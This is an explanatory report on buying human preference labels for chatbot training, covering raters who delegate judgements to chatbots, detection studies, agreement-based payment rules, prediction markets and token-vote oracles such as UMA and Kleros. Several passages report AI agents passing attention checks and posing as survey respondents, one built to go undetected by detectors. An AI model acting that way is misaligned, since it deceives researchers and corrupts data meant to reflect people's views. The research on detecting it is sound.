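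Estimates of AI use can depend as much on the detection method as on the platform. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) reports a test of several OpenAI models' ability to pick out AI-written answers in seven surveys. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each flagged more than 40 percent of the answers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 6 percent of those and 31 percent of answers from 2023 and 2024. When the researchers looked for answers that closely resembled ones they had generated themselves, they found only 2 to 3 percent in the later surveys. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that someone used AI, because some people paste for innocent reasons. Rilla and colleagues found that 45 percent of people in a Prolific pilot did one or the other on a page with an open question.

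All of these studies used surveys or writing tasks. None measured how often raters let a chatbot choose between two answers.

### Whether agents pass attention checks

Attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", no longer show that a person is answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, found that an agent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention-check trials. In a test at Prolific, reported by Gordon (2026) in *Authenticity checks*, five agents took a survey 25 times each and passed 68 percent of the checks. Most of the failures came from an agent that Prolific had built. The people in the test passed 86 percent, so a payer who relied on these checks would keep most of the agents and lose one person in seven.

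Agents can pass, but that doesn't mean many are at work. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the responses Prolific flagged were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas real agents outperformed people on nearly every measure. He concluded that the flagged responses came from the simple scripts that have plagued online surveys for decades. Other suspicious responses may come from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes Litman, a researcher who traced apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money.

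Cost also discourages the use of agents, at least for surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. The tests never detected it, but it took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that took people 8.2, and it cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. This protects the developer in the running example less, because a rater who asks a chatbot about one pair of answers can do the clicking and doesn't need an agent.

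### What is left to detect when the answer is a click

Most of the signals in these studies come from typing. Xu and Malkin relied on pasted text, and the most effective of the five tests in the October study looked at typing speed and rhythm. A rater who chooses between A and B doesn't type anything. The developer may notice a rater copying the two answers from the page, but the rater can photograph the screen with a phone instead.

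Speed isn't a reliable sign that a rater used a language model. In the summarising task, people who admitted using one took 22 percent less time than others. In the drone survey, suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for others, although the difference could have been due to chance.

When raters write no comments, the developer can still study their choices. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, tested whether software could tell human judgements from model-made ones on that basis. They adapted detectors designed for text and gave them four judgements at a time. When each judgement consisted of several scores, for qualities such as helpfulness, the detectors were almost perfect. When each judgement was only a preference between two answers, the detectors scored about 65 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Including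 the text of the answers didn't help.

Li and colleagues then built a detector that measures features language models are known to favour in answers, such as length, polish and a confident tone. It checks whether the judgements follow those features and adds up the evidence over the whole group, because a single judgement reveals almost nothing while a batch of 40 may show a pattern. It did better than the text detectors. But plenty of people also like long, polished answers, so a developer who bans accounts on this evidence will ban some raters who did the work themselves.

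### A shared model earns the bonus for agreement

Paying raters for matching one another makes the problem worse. Suppose honest raters match each other on 70 percent of comparisons, while two raters who use the same chatbot match on 95 percent. If the chatbot also matches honest people 70 percent of the time, and a share s of the crowd uses it, then a user's chance of matching another rater is

0.95 × s + 0.70 × (1 − s)

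This is above 70 percent however few users there are. Even if the chatbot matches people only 60 percent of the time, its users come out ahead once they make up more than 22 percent of the crowd:

| Share of raters using the chatbot | Honest raters' match rate, if the chatbot matches people 70% of the time | Users' match rate | Honest raters' match rate, if the chatbot matches people 60% of the time | Users' match rate |
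|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 72.5% | 69% | 63.5% |
| 20% | 70% | 75% | 68% | 67% |
| 50% | 70% | 82.5% | 65% | 77.5% |

If a match earns a 5-cent bonus and half the crowd uses the chatbot, a chatbot user in the first case earns 4.1 cents in bonuses per judgement and an honest rater earns 3.5. The user also saves 45 seconds. As honest raters notice this and switch, the gap widens. The raters don't need to collude, because using the same chatbot makes their answers more likely to match.

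The multi-task rule, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, doesn't help. If both answers are equally likely to appear first, two honest raters score 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 and two chatbot users score 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The rule rewards the use of the chatbot's opinions because they do carry information about the answers.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, change how the payer calculates the chance agreement subtracted from raters' scores. The payer also has a chatbot judge the comparisons, and measures chance agreement only across those on which the chatbot gave the same answer. For example, where the chatbot chose the first answer on the screen, honest raters choose it 70 percent of the time. Two honest raters therefore match across different comparisons 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). They match on the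 same comparison 70 percent of the time, so they score 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12. Two users of that chatbot choose the first answer 95 percent of the time, match across different comparisons 90.5 percent of the time and score only 0.045. An honest rater paired with a chatbot user scores 0.02. If a fifth of the crowd uses the chatbot, honest raters average 0.10 and users 0.025. Under the ordinary rule, they would average 0.20 and 0.25.

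The researchers tested this on 10,461 real comparisons of chatbot answers by raters from Prolific. They replaced some of the raters with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common label. Then they measured how often each method scored a real rater above a simulated one:

| Method | Average | Level it fell below in the worst tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|
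| Output agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Dawid-Skene accuracy estimates | 68% | 41% |
| Correlated agreement | 70% | 43% |
| Correlated agreement after allowing for GPT-4's answers | 85% | 77% |

In a bad trial, the older methods did worse than a coin toss, so a payer who used them to remove cheats would have removed honest people first. But the new method works well only if the payer consults the same chatbot as the raters. In the example above, if the developer picked a chatbot that agreed with the raters' only 80 percent of the time, chatbot users would average 0.12 and honest raters 0.11. The method can also fail against someone who forms an opinion and then mixes it with the chatbot's. An honest rater who happens to share the chatbot's tastes scores as badly as someone who copies it.

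### A model's preferences, labelled as human

Developers buy value labels to train a model on what people think is good. If raters submit a chatbot's choices instead, the reward model learns that chatbot's preferences and passes them on to the new model. Any excessive preference in the old chatbot, such as for long answers, is rewarded again in the new one, and the records wrongly attribute it to people.

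Developers sometimes want labels from a model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, describes giving language models much the same labelling guideline as the human raters. Such labels don't mislead anyone about public opinion, because the developer knows that a model produced them.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) gives the best evidence of how much a model's suggestions can sway people on questions without a single right answer. In the study, 410 people tagged quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or street violence. Some of them saw tags suggested by a language model. This group worked no faster than the others but felt more confident, and they accepted so many suggestions that the overall distribution of tags changed. When the researchers used these labels to grade the model, its measured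 performance improved. A developer who tests a new chatbot against labels from raters who consulted a similar one would also get an inflated score.

These people saw the model's suggestions but still had to read the text. Someone who delegates the whole judgement presumably follows the model more closely.

Other studies have found that models make answers more alike. In the summarising task, model-written summaries scored 46 percent on a measure of similarity, compared with 27 percent for human ones. Xu and Malkin found that people suspected of using a model mentioned more themes in their answers about drones but expressed them in more similar ways. Both findings concern writing, and a choice between two answers leaves much less room for variety. The tests by Zhang, Pang and colleagues are more relevant to preferences. Even after the researchers allowed for a model's answers, human raters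 shared something that none of the five models tried could reproduce, and a developer paying for human judgement loses this when raters use a model.

It is harder to show that models have changed the opinions that surveys record. On six of nine multiple-choice questions about drones, suspected model users answered differently from everyone else. They were more comfortable, for example, with a drone filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. Those answers could have come from a model, or from people who used a model only for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the others. In the October study, people who failed the AI tests were more likely to call it ethical to use AI in surveys. Removing them brought the Mechanical Turk average close to that of people who took the survey in person. But people who use AI in surveys may well think it is ethical, so some of those answers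 may have been sincere.

### What the defences achieve

The cheapest defence is to ask raters not to use a language model. Veselovsky and colleagues tested combinations of requests and obstacles on 720 people. Telling people directly not to use a model, and showing them the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut estimated use from 28 to 16 percent. A vaguer request to summarise "in your own words" made almost no difference. In the drone survey, asking people on Prolific to promise not to use AI reduced suspected cases from 8 percent to none, but with 50 people in each group this could have been chance.

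Asking for answers without AI also stops some agents from completing a survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin sent three commercial agents to their survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 attempts at the basic survey but refused all 30 when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent still completed seven of its 30 attempts at that second version. The request costs the developer nothing, although Rilla and colleagues warn that reminding people about AI may make them suspicious and change how they answer.

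Blocking copy and paste does not reliably stop raters from using a language model. Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5 percent of people still used one. That is far below 84 percent, but the ban also removed the researchers' main way of spotting model use. About 14 percent of responses lacked the usual keystroke records, probably because people had tampered with the page. Another problem was that 29 percent of people gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

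So less use of AI didn't bring better data. Veselovsky and colleagues saw a milder version of this, in which people asked directly not to use a model kept fewer of the important keywords in their summaries. If a ban makes chatbot users in the father's case click at random instead, the developer gets a score gap of 0.75 rather than 1.88 or −0.03. Careful people would have given 1.39. The ban helps only if raters also have a reason to read, and 5 cents for a minute's work gives them little reason to.

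Platforms have begun to sell tools for detecting AI use, which Prolific calls authenticity checks. Its first, from May 2025, tracks more than 15 kinds of behaviour, including pasting and switching tabs, while someone writes an answer. The second, from February 2026, looks for signs that software is operating the browser. Gordon reports that it caught all of the agents in Prolific's test and wrongly flagged none of the 125 people. With samples of that size, the true error rates could still be as high as 2 or 3 percent. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake and hasn't let outside researchers examine the tool. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) similarly objects that nobody has independently tested platforms' defences against people trying to beat them. Prolific does refund twice the cost of any response that turns out to come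 from an agent, according to Bradley (2026) in *The AI agent debate in online research*.

Less accurate tools can do more harm than good when agents are rare. In Gordon's test, tracking mouse movements caught 94 percent of agents and cleared 96 percent of people. If 1 percent of the developer's 1,250 accounts were agents, the method would catch about 12 of them and flag about 50 people, so four out of five bans would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

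A tool that checks written answers for AI use can't help with pairwise comparisons, because the rater writes nothing. A tool that detects automated software would stop an agent, but not a person who reads a chatbot's verdict on a phone and clicks the same answer. Identity checks would also miss that person, because they verify who owns an account but not who made the judgement. They do make it harder for one person to run many agents at once.

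Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowds. Forty-four of the 100 had seen raters use language models. Nearly all of the 44 had expected it, and most had tried to prevent it, usually with warnings or attention checks. Afterwards, 39 percent of the 44 rejected work and the same share blocked raters, often because the writing sounded like AI or arrived too quickly. Honest raters who write well and work fast could be rejected for the same reasons, which would hurt them on platforms where a rejection damages a rater's record.

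Xu and Malkin suggest the stronger measures of recording raters' screens or having them work in a locked-down browser like those universities use for online exams. Neither would detect a rater using a separate phone. Both would also require raters to accept surveillance for a few cents, and those with opinions they would rather keep private are the most likely to refuse.

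## Prediction markets and the token votes that settle them

Traders in a prediction market can be as anonymous as raters, open several accounts and ask a chatbot for advice, and the market may still forecast well. They usually trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents amounts to a forecast of 60 percent. A trader who thinks the real chance is 80 percent expects to make 20 cents on each contract bought at that price. Traders who misjudge the chance lose money on average, whereas a rater who clicks without thinking keeps the 5 cents.

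### Why anonymous traders can forecast well

Some markets replace buying and selling with a formula called a market scoring rule. Traders take turns changing the current forecast, and once the outcome arrives, each earns

ln (probability this trader gave to what happened / probability the previous trader gave it)

Suppose the question is whether a state will make drivers retake their test at 80 by the end of next year, and a point is worth $10. A trader who moves the forecast from 60 to 80 percent gains $2.88 if the law passes and loses $6.93 if it doesn't. If the chance really is 80 percent, the trader gains 92 cents on average.

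A trader gains nothing by using extra accounts. If they move the forecast to 70 percent with one account and to 80 with another, the accounts earn $1.54 and $1.34 when the law passes, the same $2.88 in total that a single account would earn. Asking a chatbot does no harm, because a trader who follows bad advice loses money.

The formula also makes distorting the forecast expensive. If the real chance is 80 percent and a lobbyist pushes the forecast down to 40, the lobbyist loses $3.35 on average. The next trader to move it back to 80 gains $3.35 on average. This protection depends on other traders noticing and having the money to respond.

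Prediction markets have a good record on accuracy. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites a study of five US presidential elections in which market forecasts were closer to the result than polls 74 percent of the time. It also cites a review of 160 publications that found markets 79 percent more accurate than other forecasting methods.

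Some people try to cheat by changing the outcome instead of the forecast. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, mention research on markets that settle automatically on a cryptocurrency's price, which traders can move just before settlement. They also mention research on insiders who trade through several linked accounts. An insider's trades take money from other traders but make the forecast more accurate.

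### Values have no settlement date

No outcome would settle the daughter's question about her father and his car keys. He may have an accident next month or drive safely for another ten years, but people who weigh his safety against his independence differently will still disagree about which answer was better.

The developer could let people bet on consequences instead. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes earlier proposals to run a separate market for each possible action and use the prices to guide the decision. One market might forecast the accident rate among users' parents if the chatbot recommends a driving assessment, and another the rate if it recommends taking away the keys. The developer would have to give each option some chance of being tried, because bets on an untried option can't settle. The prices can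 also mislead. In the paper's example, governments adopt an effective health measure only when many people are dying, so the market forecasts more deaths with the measure than without it. The developer also has to choose accidents as the outcome that matters before anyone can bet, so it makes the value judgement it wanted from the crowd.

Another option is to settle the bets on a survey result, such as the share of 1,000 people who prefer answer A. Traders would then have a good reason to forecast public opinion accurately, but the developer would still have to pay for an honest survey.

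### Settling on a later trader's forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that settles without any outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small probability α (alpha). The last trader's forecast, r, then stands in for the outcome. A trader who moved the forecast from p to q earns

r × ln (q / p) + (1 − r) × ln ((1 − q) / (1 − p))

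At $10 a point, someone who moved the forecast from 60 to 80 percent gains $1.90 if the last trader says 90 percent and loses $2.03 if the last trader says 50. If everyone repeats the first forecast, nobody earns anything, because nobody has moved it. This improves on output agreement, which pays people most when they all give the same answer.

The difficulty is that later traders learn from earlier ones. Two confident forecasts that agree score better than two hesitant ones, so a trader might exaggerate to make the last trader more confident. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last k traders a flat fee and apply the formula only to people who traded before them. Each of the traders in between brings some information of their own, and this gradually washes out the effect of a false report. Suppose every trader has a private hint that is right with probability h. A false report then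 shifts the last forecast that the liar should expect by at most

¼ × (h / (1 − h) − (1 − h) / h) × (2√(h(1 − h)))^k

Keeping this shift below one percentage point takes 11 traders in between if the hints are right 90 percent of the time, and 45 if they are right 70 percent of the time. To have another 45 traders paid under the formula, the developer would set α to 1/90. The market would then have 90 traders on average, whereas the developer in the running example planned to buy five labels per pair.

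Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under several assumptions. Traders must be fully rational and indifferent to risk, start from the same beliefs, and know all this about one another. Different hints must lead to different forecasts. The hints must also be independent of one another given the true answer, and each must be informative but not close to conclusive. They note that ordinary prediction markets need much the same assumptions, except for the last condition.

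The father's case has no true answer, so raters can't have hints about it. The developer could define the true answer as whatever most of the crowd prefers, which would make a rater's own preference a hint. But once enough people have traded, everyone knows that A is more popular, and the forecast approaches 100 percent. A rater who prefers B then makes money by forecasting A. The five labels at least gave the developer a chance of seeing that a fifth of the crowd disagrees.

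The proof also assumes that each trader takes part only once. Someone with many accounts could move the forecast early with one account and then use others to push the last forecast in the same direction. Any accounts among the last k would collect the flat fee whatever forecasts they were used to make.

Experiments with similar markets give little reason for confidence. Lehmann reviews one in which people recruited on Prolific traded play money on the share of black balls in an urn. A market that closed at random and settled on its own final price was as accurate as one that settled on the truth. But very few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have known which kind of market they were in. In an experiment with 78 people, three kinds of self-settling market did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and none of the three beat chance on yes-or-no questions. A market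 on whether psychology studies would replicate predicted 75 percent of the results correctly and paid out on its final prices because the replications were late. The traders had expected it to settle on the results, so their accuracy is not evidence for self-settling markets. Lehmann calls a self-settling market a bubble with no fundamental value. Srinivasan and colleagues say their design still needs testing on people.

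### Voting on what happened

A prediction market needs a way to establish the outcome. Kalshi, a US exchange, leaves this to its staff. A program that holds traders' money on a blockchain can't get outside information on its own, so it needs an oracle, a mechanism that supplies it. For prices and sports scores, the oracle can be an automatic data feed. For questions that require reading and interpretation, it is often another paid crowd of pseudonymous people.

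*SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) set out the basic design, which is named after Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Buterin imagines two prisoners in separate rooms who go free only if they pick the same number from a list. Most people would pick 100,000 over numbers like 59,049 and 76,241, because they expect the other prisoner to find it special too. Buterin argues that when strangers have to report the same fact, the true answer stands out as 100,000 does.

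In his example, participants report the price of a cryptocurrency in two steps. Each first publishes a code computed from their answer and their account address, which commits them to the answer without letting others see and copy it. They then reveal their answers, and everyone whose answer falls in the middle half of the range earns a reward. For a yes-or-no question, voters must also include a secret random number when computing the code, because otherwise anyone could compute the codes for both answers and see which one matches.

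Later versions add a stake, a deposit that voters can lose. Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, gives a simple form of the rule for a voter who holds h tokens:

+δ × h for voting with the majority

−δ × h for voting against it

If δ is 1 percent, someone with 1,000 tokens gains or loses 10. Confiscating part of a stake is called slashing. The rule amounts to output agreement with a fine for dissent, so when people vote on value labels, it also rewards them for choosing the answer they expect to win.

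Buterin recognised that anyone with more than half the votes could dictate the answer. Someone with 49 percent could announce a false answer in advance and win because others would fear ending up in the minority. In theory, even someone with 1 percent could succeed by promising a tiny reward for the false answer. He dismissed this as absurd in practice, since it would be hard to get everyone to abandon the truth at once.

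### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

A year later, Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, took bribery more seriously after the computer scientist Andrew Miller thought of a cheaper method. Suppose voters earn a reward P for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber wants B to win and promises to pay P + ε (epsilon, a small extra amount) to everyone who votes for B, but only if A wins. With a reward of 5 cents and an extra cent from the briber, a voter faces these payments:

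| | Voting for A | Voting for B |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for A | P = 5 cents | P + ε = 6 cents |
| Most others vote for B | 0 | P = 5 cents |

Voting for B pays 1 cent more if A wins and 5 cents more if B wins. A voter who cares only about money therefore votes for B, even if they are sure the attack will fail. If everyone does this, B wins and the briber owes nothing.

Voters have to believe the briber's promise, but a blockchain contract can hold the money and pay it out automatically. The briber needs $6 for 100 voters. If only 40 of them take the offer and A wins, the briber pays $2.40. Secret voting doesn't prevent the bribe, because voters can prove how they voted by disclosing their secret number, as Schuh points out.

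Deposits make the attack harder. If voters in the minority also lose a deposit D, the briber must promise each voter more than P + D to cover the loss of taking the bribe and ending up in the minority. With a $10 deposit, the briber needs about $1,006 for 100 voters instead of $6. The briber still pays nothing if the attack works, but fewer people have the money to back the promise. Buterin favours a version in which the minority loses more of its deposit the closer the vote is.

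He considers two other defences. A later vote could decide who deserved the reward in an earlier one, so a briber would have to corrupt every future round. But a briber who bought one distant round outright would give voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to cooperate with the bribe. Voters could also agree to split 51 to 49, so A wins and the 49 percent collect the bribe, but then each of the 51 percent would gain by switching.

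Buterin points out that Bitcoin has a similar weakness. At the time, a miner earned 25 bitcoins for extending the winning version of the ledger, and an attacker could have promised 25.01 to miners who backed a fraudulent version if it lost. Bitcoin survived anyway, and Buterin thinks voting schemes might too, because enough people may act honestly to make an attacker unsure of success. Such honesty is more plausible for facts than for value labels, because someone paid 6 cents to report a false price knows it is a lie, while someone paid to choose B despite mildly preferring A may not feel they have done anything wrong.

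### Random juries and token votes

Kleros, which runs on Ethereum, uses this kind of voting to settle disputes such as whether a freelancer finished a job. As Schuh describes it, people deposit the Kleros token to become eligible as jurors, and the system draws a jury at random, favoring those who deposit more. Jurors vote in secret and then reveal their votes. Those who voted for the winning option share the fees and the deposits taken from those who didn't. Anyone unhappy with the result can appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one, so a jury of three becomes seven, then 15, then 31. Kleros has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019.

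Larger juries are harder to bribe and can be more accurate. If each juror independently has an 80 percent chance of being right, a majority of three is right 90 percent of the time and a majority of seven 97 percent of the time. But adding jurors reduces accuracy if each has only a 40 percent chance, from 35 percent with three jurors to about 13 percent with 31. Schuh warns that jurors often share the same misinformation, so a large jury may provide fewer independent judgements than it has jurors.

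In the father's case, a larger jury only makes the common view more certain to win. Schuh's system, Accord, follows the economics of Kleros. In a worked example, each juror deposits at least 1,000 units and loses 200 for voting against the final ruling. Suppose a jury of three decides between A and B, and 20 percent of potential jurors prefer B. If the other two jurors vote honestly and nobody appeals, a juror has a 64 percent chance of losing 200 units by voting for B and a 4 percent chance by voting for A.

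UMA, the system that settles disputes for the prediction market Polymarket, is an optimistic oracle, meaning that it accepts an answer unless someone objects. One person proposes the outcome and puts up a bond, typically $750. Others then have between two hours and two days to challenge it by putting up the same amount. If someone does, holders of the UMA token, rather than a jury, vote on the answer. Those who have staked more tokens get more votes, and an answer needs 65 percent to win. The vote takes two to four days. Stakers who vote for the losing side or fail to vote forfeit part of their stake.

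### What Polymarket's voters have had to decide

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. People had traded about $7 million on it. Liu, Yang and colleagues recount that someone proposed "Yes" although there was no deal, the proposal was challenged, and UMA's voters approved it anyway. Schuh reports that one holder with about 25 percent of the votes, cast through three accounts, changed the outcome. Polymarket called it an unprecedented governance attack. A quarter of the votes is well short of 65 percent, so others must have voted the same way. Some may have believed the answer was right, and others may have followed the large holder for fear of losing their stake, as Buterin had predicted.

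The ruling on the minerals deal was wrong on the public evidence. In other disputes, people agreed on what had happened but not on what the contract meant. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over $200 million in trading on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. UMA's voters ruled that this was not a suit, and a co-founder of UMA rejected claims that the voters had manipulated the result.

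In another market, traders bet on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by a set deadline. Strategy sold some in May 2026, before the deadline, but didn't disclose the sale until after the deadline. The ruling was "No", and traders sued Polymarket over it.

A larger dispute began in June 2026, when the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days. 杨 reports in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* that traders had bet more than $345 million on Polymarket contracts about a peace deal. The contracts required an agreement stating that the conflict had ended or would permanently cease, and excluded a temporary ceasefire. Someone proposed "Yes" as the outcome, and UMA token holders challenged it because nobody had signed an agreement and a 60-day arrangement did not seem permanent. Supporters of "Yes" quoted Pakistan's prime minister, who had described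 the deal as an immediate and permanent end to military operations.

The token holders had not yet voted when 杨 wrote, or when *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) covered the dispute the same week. The dispute was still active on 6 July. *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) describes the memorandum as temporary, because it commits the two sides to 60 days of talks on a final agreement.

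People who vote on such questions may have bets on the answer, and they don't have to give their names or disclose conflicts of interest. 杨 cites a Bloomberg analysis that found nine wallets held more than half of the tokens used in these votes. Trading continues during a dispute, so people can bet on how the vote will go.

Deciding what "permanent" means in a contract is much like labeling values. Paying voters for joining the majority gives them an incentive to guess how the largest token holders will read the contract.

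### How much has to be at stake

Bribery and vote-buying are worthwhile when the market is large enough. Once the outcome is clear, contracts on the losing side may cost 2 cents each. Someone who buys them and then gets the vote to go the wrong way receives $1 for each. Liu, Yang and colleagues derive a condition that makes this unprofitable:

stake needed to control the vote ≥ gain from corrupting it

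With a 65 percent threshold, the total stake behind a vote must be at least the gain from a false result divided by 0.65. If that gain is $1 million, voters must together stake about $1.54 million. The same money can't fully protect several markets at once. A voter with $1 million who backs two markets that each need $600 000 has obligations of $1.2 million but can lose only $1 million.

The condition works only if dishonest voters lose their stake. Under UMA's rules, the vote defines the right answer, so a corrupt majority keeps its stake and the honest minority pays the penalty. The main deterrent is that a scandal might lower the token's price. Liu, Yang and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer can confiscate the stakes of people who voted for a false answer and use the money to compensate traders, but doesn't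 reverse the result.

They also calculate what it would cost to get enough people to vote. Checking the evidence takes time, and voters share a fixed reward in proportion to their stakes. A voter takes part if

reward × (own stake / total stake) ≥ cost of checking

Someone with a fifth of the total stake would receive $2 of a $10 reward, which is enough if checking costs $1. In simulations with records of 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets and the stakes of UMA's voters at the time, the researchers tried three average costs of checking. The rewards below would have been enough for 99 percent of the markets that UMA's stakes could protect:

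| Average cost of checking, per voter | Example | Reward per market |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | An AI model does most of the work | about $20 |
| $1 | Five minutes of a person's time | about $120 |
| $4 | Twenty minutes of a person's time | about $480 |

A single forfeited $750 bond would cover even the highest of these. But 24 markets had so much money bet on them that all of UMA's available stake could not have protected them.

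These sums, though small for a prediction market, are very large for a labelling project. The $120 would buy 2,400 labels at 5 cents each, and the developer's whole $2,500 budget would pay for about 20 such votes. Most markets would need less than $120, but even the $1 for five minutes' checking is 20 times what the developer pays for a label.

The rewards are this low partly because one or a few large token holders can often supply all the stake a market needs. One honest voter with a lot to lose may be enough to settle a question of fact, but a value label from one voter reflects only that voter's opinion, however large the stake.

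In the father's case, suppose that controlling the verdict is worth $5 to the rater who lost a brother to an elderly driver. An attacker needs three of the five votes, so the security condition requires three deposits to total $5, and each rater must deposit $1.67 for the chance to earn 5 cents. If the majority decides who loses a deposit, a rater who honestly prefers B ends up in the minority 82 percent of the time and loses $1.37 on average. If a reviewer decides instead, raters risk their deposits whenever they disagree with the reviewer, who would presumably work for the developer.

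Liu, Yang and colleagues assume that every market has a correct answer that voters can find. They exclude ambiguous markets, like the ones about the suit and the bitcoin sale, because punishing voters for a wrong answer has no clear meaning when no single answer is right. They recommend clearer wording, named sources and rules for borderline cases before trading begins. A developer can do the same with labelling guidelines, but raters then apply the developer's standard instead of giving their own opinions.

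### Why most proposals go unchallenged

Most outcomes are settled without a dispute, so the famous cases are not typical. Kota reports that people challenge about 1.5 percent of the outcomes proposed to UMA. Wen and colleagues found that 558 of 140,582 Polymarket events, or 0.4 percent, had been disputed by late October 2025, although those events accounted for $972 million in trading.

Most challenges are also routine. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that 54 percent of 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 ended in a ruling of "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an outcome before the market could settle. Only 2 percent ended in "unknown". Outsiders can find the answer to many disputes. Wen and colleagues let language models search the web for information from before the vote, and the best model matched UMA's ruling in 90 percent of 259 disputes. This suggests that the rulings mostly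 follow the public evidence, although the minerals deal shows that UMA can be wrong.

Kota's experiments suggest a cheap way to separate easy questions from hard ones. Three language models judged 1,189 Kalshi questions whose outcomes were known. A confidence-weighted vote among them was right 83 percent of the time, rising to 98 percent on the 47 percent of questions where all three agreed with high confidence. Letting the models debate first reduced accuracy to about 76 percent, because some models abandoned correct answers in response to confident wrong ones. A platform could settle the confident, unanimous cases automatically and pay people to examine the rest.

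When nobody challenges a proposal in a prediction market, that is good evidence the proposal is correct, because traders who stand to lose money have a strong reason to check it and a challenger with clear evidence can expect to win. The developer could copy the system by having one rater propose a label and letting others challenge it. If ten people see the proposal that A is better in the father's case, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of them prefers B. But that person has no evidence to offer, expects to lose the vote and would forfeit a bond by objecting. The label would probably go through unchallenged, and the developer's records would look the same as if everybody had agreed.

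## What paid crowds have delivered: panels, volunteers and token platforms

Researchers and companies have bought many millions of judgements from online crowds, and some have measured the quality of those judgements. No single measurement can show whether value labels are good. In the running example, the developer who buys labels on the father and his car keys would want to know whether raters read both answers, whether they would choose the same one again, and whether the choice reflects their real opinion. The developer would also want to know whether the raters include the kinds of people whose views it wants, and whether training on their labels improves the chatbot's advice. Most of the evidence is about raters' attention, because that is the easiest of these to measure.

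### Attention and the cost of a usable respondent

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same survey to about 2,700 US adults from five sources. These were Mechanical Turk, Prolific, the survey company Qualtrics, a pool of psychology students, and CloudResearch, a service that recruits on Mechanical Turk but filters the accounts. No platform funded the study. Respondents counted as usable if they met all of these conditions:

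- They failed at most one of five attention checks and took at least three minutes.
- Nobody else shared their account, internet address or location.
- They wrote something meaningful in the comment box or left it blank.
- They did not tick a box saying that their own data were poor, which would not have affected their pay.

| Source | Usable respondents | Cost per usable respondent | Remembered which video they had seen | Correlation between two answers to the same question |
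|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 26% | $4.36 | 52% | 0.54 |
| CloudResearch | 62% | $2.00 | 82% | 0.87 |
| Prolific | 68% | $1.90 | 83% | 0.87 |
| Qualtrics | 53% | $8.17 | 75% | 0.88 |
| Students | 53% | $0 | 73% | 0.69 |

More than twice as many CloudResearch respondents as Mechanical Turk ones were usable. The filters probably explain the difference, since both groups came from the same marketplace and earned the same 96 cents.

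The 26 percent for Mechanical Turk partly reflects strict rules. Of the people there, 94 percent selected "strongly agree" when told to and 98 percent could multiply three by four. The figure is low mainly because only 53 percent had a location that nobody else shared and only 54 percent vouched for their own data. Two honest people in the same town may appear to share a location. But Mechanical Turk also came last on remembering the video and on repeating an answer, neither of which depends on location.

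All of these Mechanical Turk respondents had approval ratings of at least 95 percent. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains that this filter does little because academic researchers are expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, so an account that produces poor data can still have few rejections.

Suppose the developer pays 5 cents per judgement plus the platform fees that Douglas and colleagues paid, 20 percent on Mechanical Turk and 30 percent on Prolific. If the usable shares were the same as in the survey, a usable label would cost about 23 cents from a crowd like Mechanical Turk's and just under 10 cents from one like Prolific's. The developer would also need a way to identify the unusable labels.

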